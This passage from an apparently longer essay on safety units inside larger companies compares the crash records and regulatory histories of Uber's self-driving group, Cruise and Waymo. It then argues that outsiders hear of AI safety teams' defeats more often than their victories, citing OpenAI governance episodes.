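Uber developed its self-driving cars in a separate unit called the Advanced Technologies Group. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the unit's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee who was supposed to watch the road was watching a video on her phone.

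The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed the unit for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests as further factors.

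The group had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019), and less than five months before the crash it had gone from two people in each test car to one. Transport Topics adds that the group had no standard operating procedures and no manager whose job was to prevent accidents.

Uber had put its most dangerous work in a separate group without making anyone there responsible for safety. A unit set up that way is still a product team, but it works on a more dangerous product. The change to one operator also mattered more because the group had so few other safeguards. Uber later told the NTSB that its improved software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that more careful testing might have found the fault.

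### Cruise under General Motors

Cruise, a company with its own board, was more separate than Uber's group. The carmaker General Motors (GM) owned 80% of Cruise. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

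Cruise's statements to regulators after the crash did the company more damage than the crash itself. Before the end of the month, regulators were alleging that Cruise had withheld important details, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended its driverless permit (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and report to the boards of Cruise and its GM parent companies. The firm found that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). GM blamed poor leadership. Readers would normally have reason to doubt a favourable report that Cruise had paid for, but this one was unfavourable and Cruise published it.

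The software engineer Dan Luu, who wrote a condensed version of the report, saw a clash of cultures in it. Luu thinks the behaviour the investigators condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, the separation protected the less careful company. GM had decades of experience with recalls and safety regulators, but Cruise was free to deal with regulators as a start-up would. Calder intends the reverse, a careful unit inside a fast company, but it would get the same result as Cruise if it staffed the hospital unit from the chatbot team and let the new managers keep their old habits.

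GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. A separate board could not prevent that, because the money came from the parent.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has done much better than either. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is now a separate company under Alphabet. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years.

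By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 55 fewer (95%) |

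In the first row, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 182. The company counts every crash its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. It has to adjust the human figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo had 4% more of these crashes. IIHS did the analysis independently, but Waymo supplied the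 mileage data, and the crash reports were ones that companies had submitted to the government.

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Waymo made corrections and the state imposed restrictions, but in November three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame where a crew was working, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol officer who was holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

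The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo then issued two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over situations where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The freeway recall covered 4,488 cars and followed 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo still had no final fix at the end of November.

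The results on city streets still stand, and the DMV let Waymo keep driving there. The DMV's order covered one use in one setting, as a safety case does.

After May, somebody at Waymo decided that the cars were ready to go back on freeways, and either overestimated the correction or accepted the risk that it would fail. A regulator had to reverse that decision. Waymo deserves more credit for stopping in the other states, since no order required it to give up those fares. But by then the California ban was national news, and a worker's death on a freeway in Phoenix would have been very hard to explain.

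### What the three car units have in common

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all separated their self-driving work from a larger business, and their results could hardly be more different. A separate unit is therefore no guarantee of safety. Nor can Waymo's structure take the credit for its record, because the companies differed in at least four other ways:

- **Technology.** Waymo had been working on the problem for nine years when Herzberg died, and its cars carry different sensors and software from Uber's.
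- **Funding.** Alphabet has supported the work since 2009. GM gave up on Cruise's taxis about a year after the San Francisco crash.
- **Pace.** Waymo's project was 11 years old before the public could ride without a driver, and the company then added cities slowly.
- **Regulation.** The NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of Uber's tests. By the time Waymo was expanding, the federal government required companies to report crashes, and California could take away a permit within weeks.

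The three companies differ in five ways, including structure, so there is no way to work out how much each difference contributed. Some of the differences also depend on each other. For example, Waymo could go slowly because Alphabet kept funding it.

Like Pellow, the fictional company that sells only dosing tools, Waymo has a single business to lose, and its very rich parent can pay for delays. Cruise had the same advantages. It sold only driverless taxi rides, and one of the world's largest carmakers owned it. These incentives probably helped both companies, but they did not stop Cruise's executives from treating regulators as opponents.

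Comparing Cruise's and Waymo's safety records directly would be more informative, but it isn't possible. The IIHS researchers identified 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes that people would normally have reported to the police. Only Waymo had published how far its cars drove without a driver, so nobody outside Cruise can tell whether 50 crashes was a lot for the distance its cars covered.

### Units that kept their authority

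None of the six units described here clearly overruled its parent on a commercial question and kept the power to do so again. Waymo's pause in the states without a ban comes closest, though there is no sign that Alphabet objected. OpenAI's decision to shelve the Astra release may be another example, but the company has not made clear whether a safety team forced it or senior executives made it themselves.

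It would be a mistake to conclude that such units always lose, because of how these cases became public:

| Unit | Who could overrule it | How outsiders learned what happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google | People familiar with the talks spoke to a newspaper |
| DeepMind Health's review panel | DeepMind and Google | DeepMind announced the transfer |
| Superalignment | The executives who allocated compute | Its leader resigned, and unnamed staff spoke to reporters |
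| Uber's test group | Uber | A woman died, and federal investigators published their findings |
| Cruise | GM | Regulators accused it of withholding details of a crash |
| Waymo | Alphabet | Crash reports, its own mileage figures and a regulator's order |

Outsiders are more likely to hear bad news than good through most of these routes. When a safety team stops a launch and keeps its budget, nobody has a reason to resign or call a journalist. Suppose safety staff at AI companies clash with product executives 100 times in a year and win 70 times. If outsiders learn of half of the 30 defeats but only a tenth of the victories, they will know of 15 defeats and 7 victories, so safety staff will seem to lose 68% of the time rather than 30%.

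Companies can also discourage former staff from discussing defeats. Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

Even a company's board may learn only by chance that a safety process was bypassed. According to Farrow and Marantz, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's directors, though he had spent many hours briefing them. One director, Tasha McCauley, found out when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a meeting. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an account in The Atlantic that also describes a breach of the review board's procedures, one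 of several matters on which the directors felt Altman had not been forthcoming.

If a hospital asked Calder how many launches its reviewers had stopped, it would have trouble interpreting the answer, as the researchers who counted Cruise's crashes did with their count. Three stopped launches in a year could mean that the reviewers are powerful, or that they objected to thirty and were overruled on twenty-seven.
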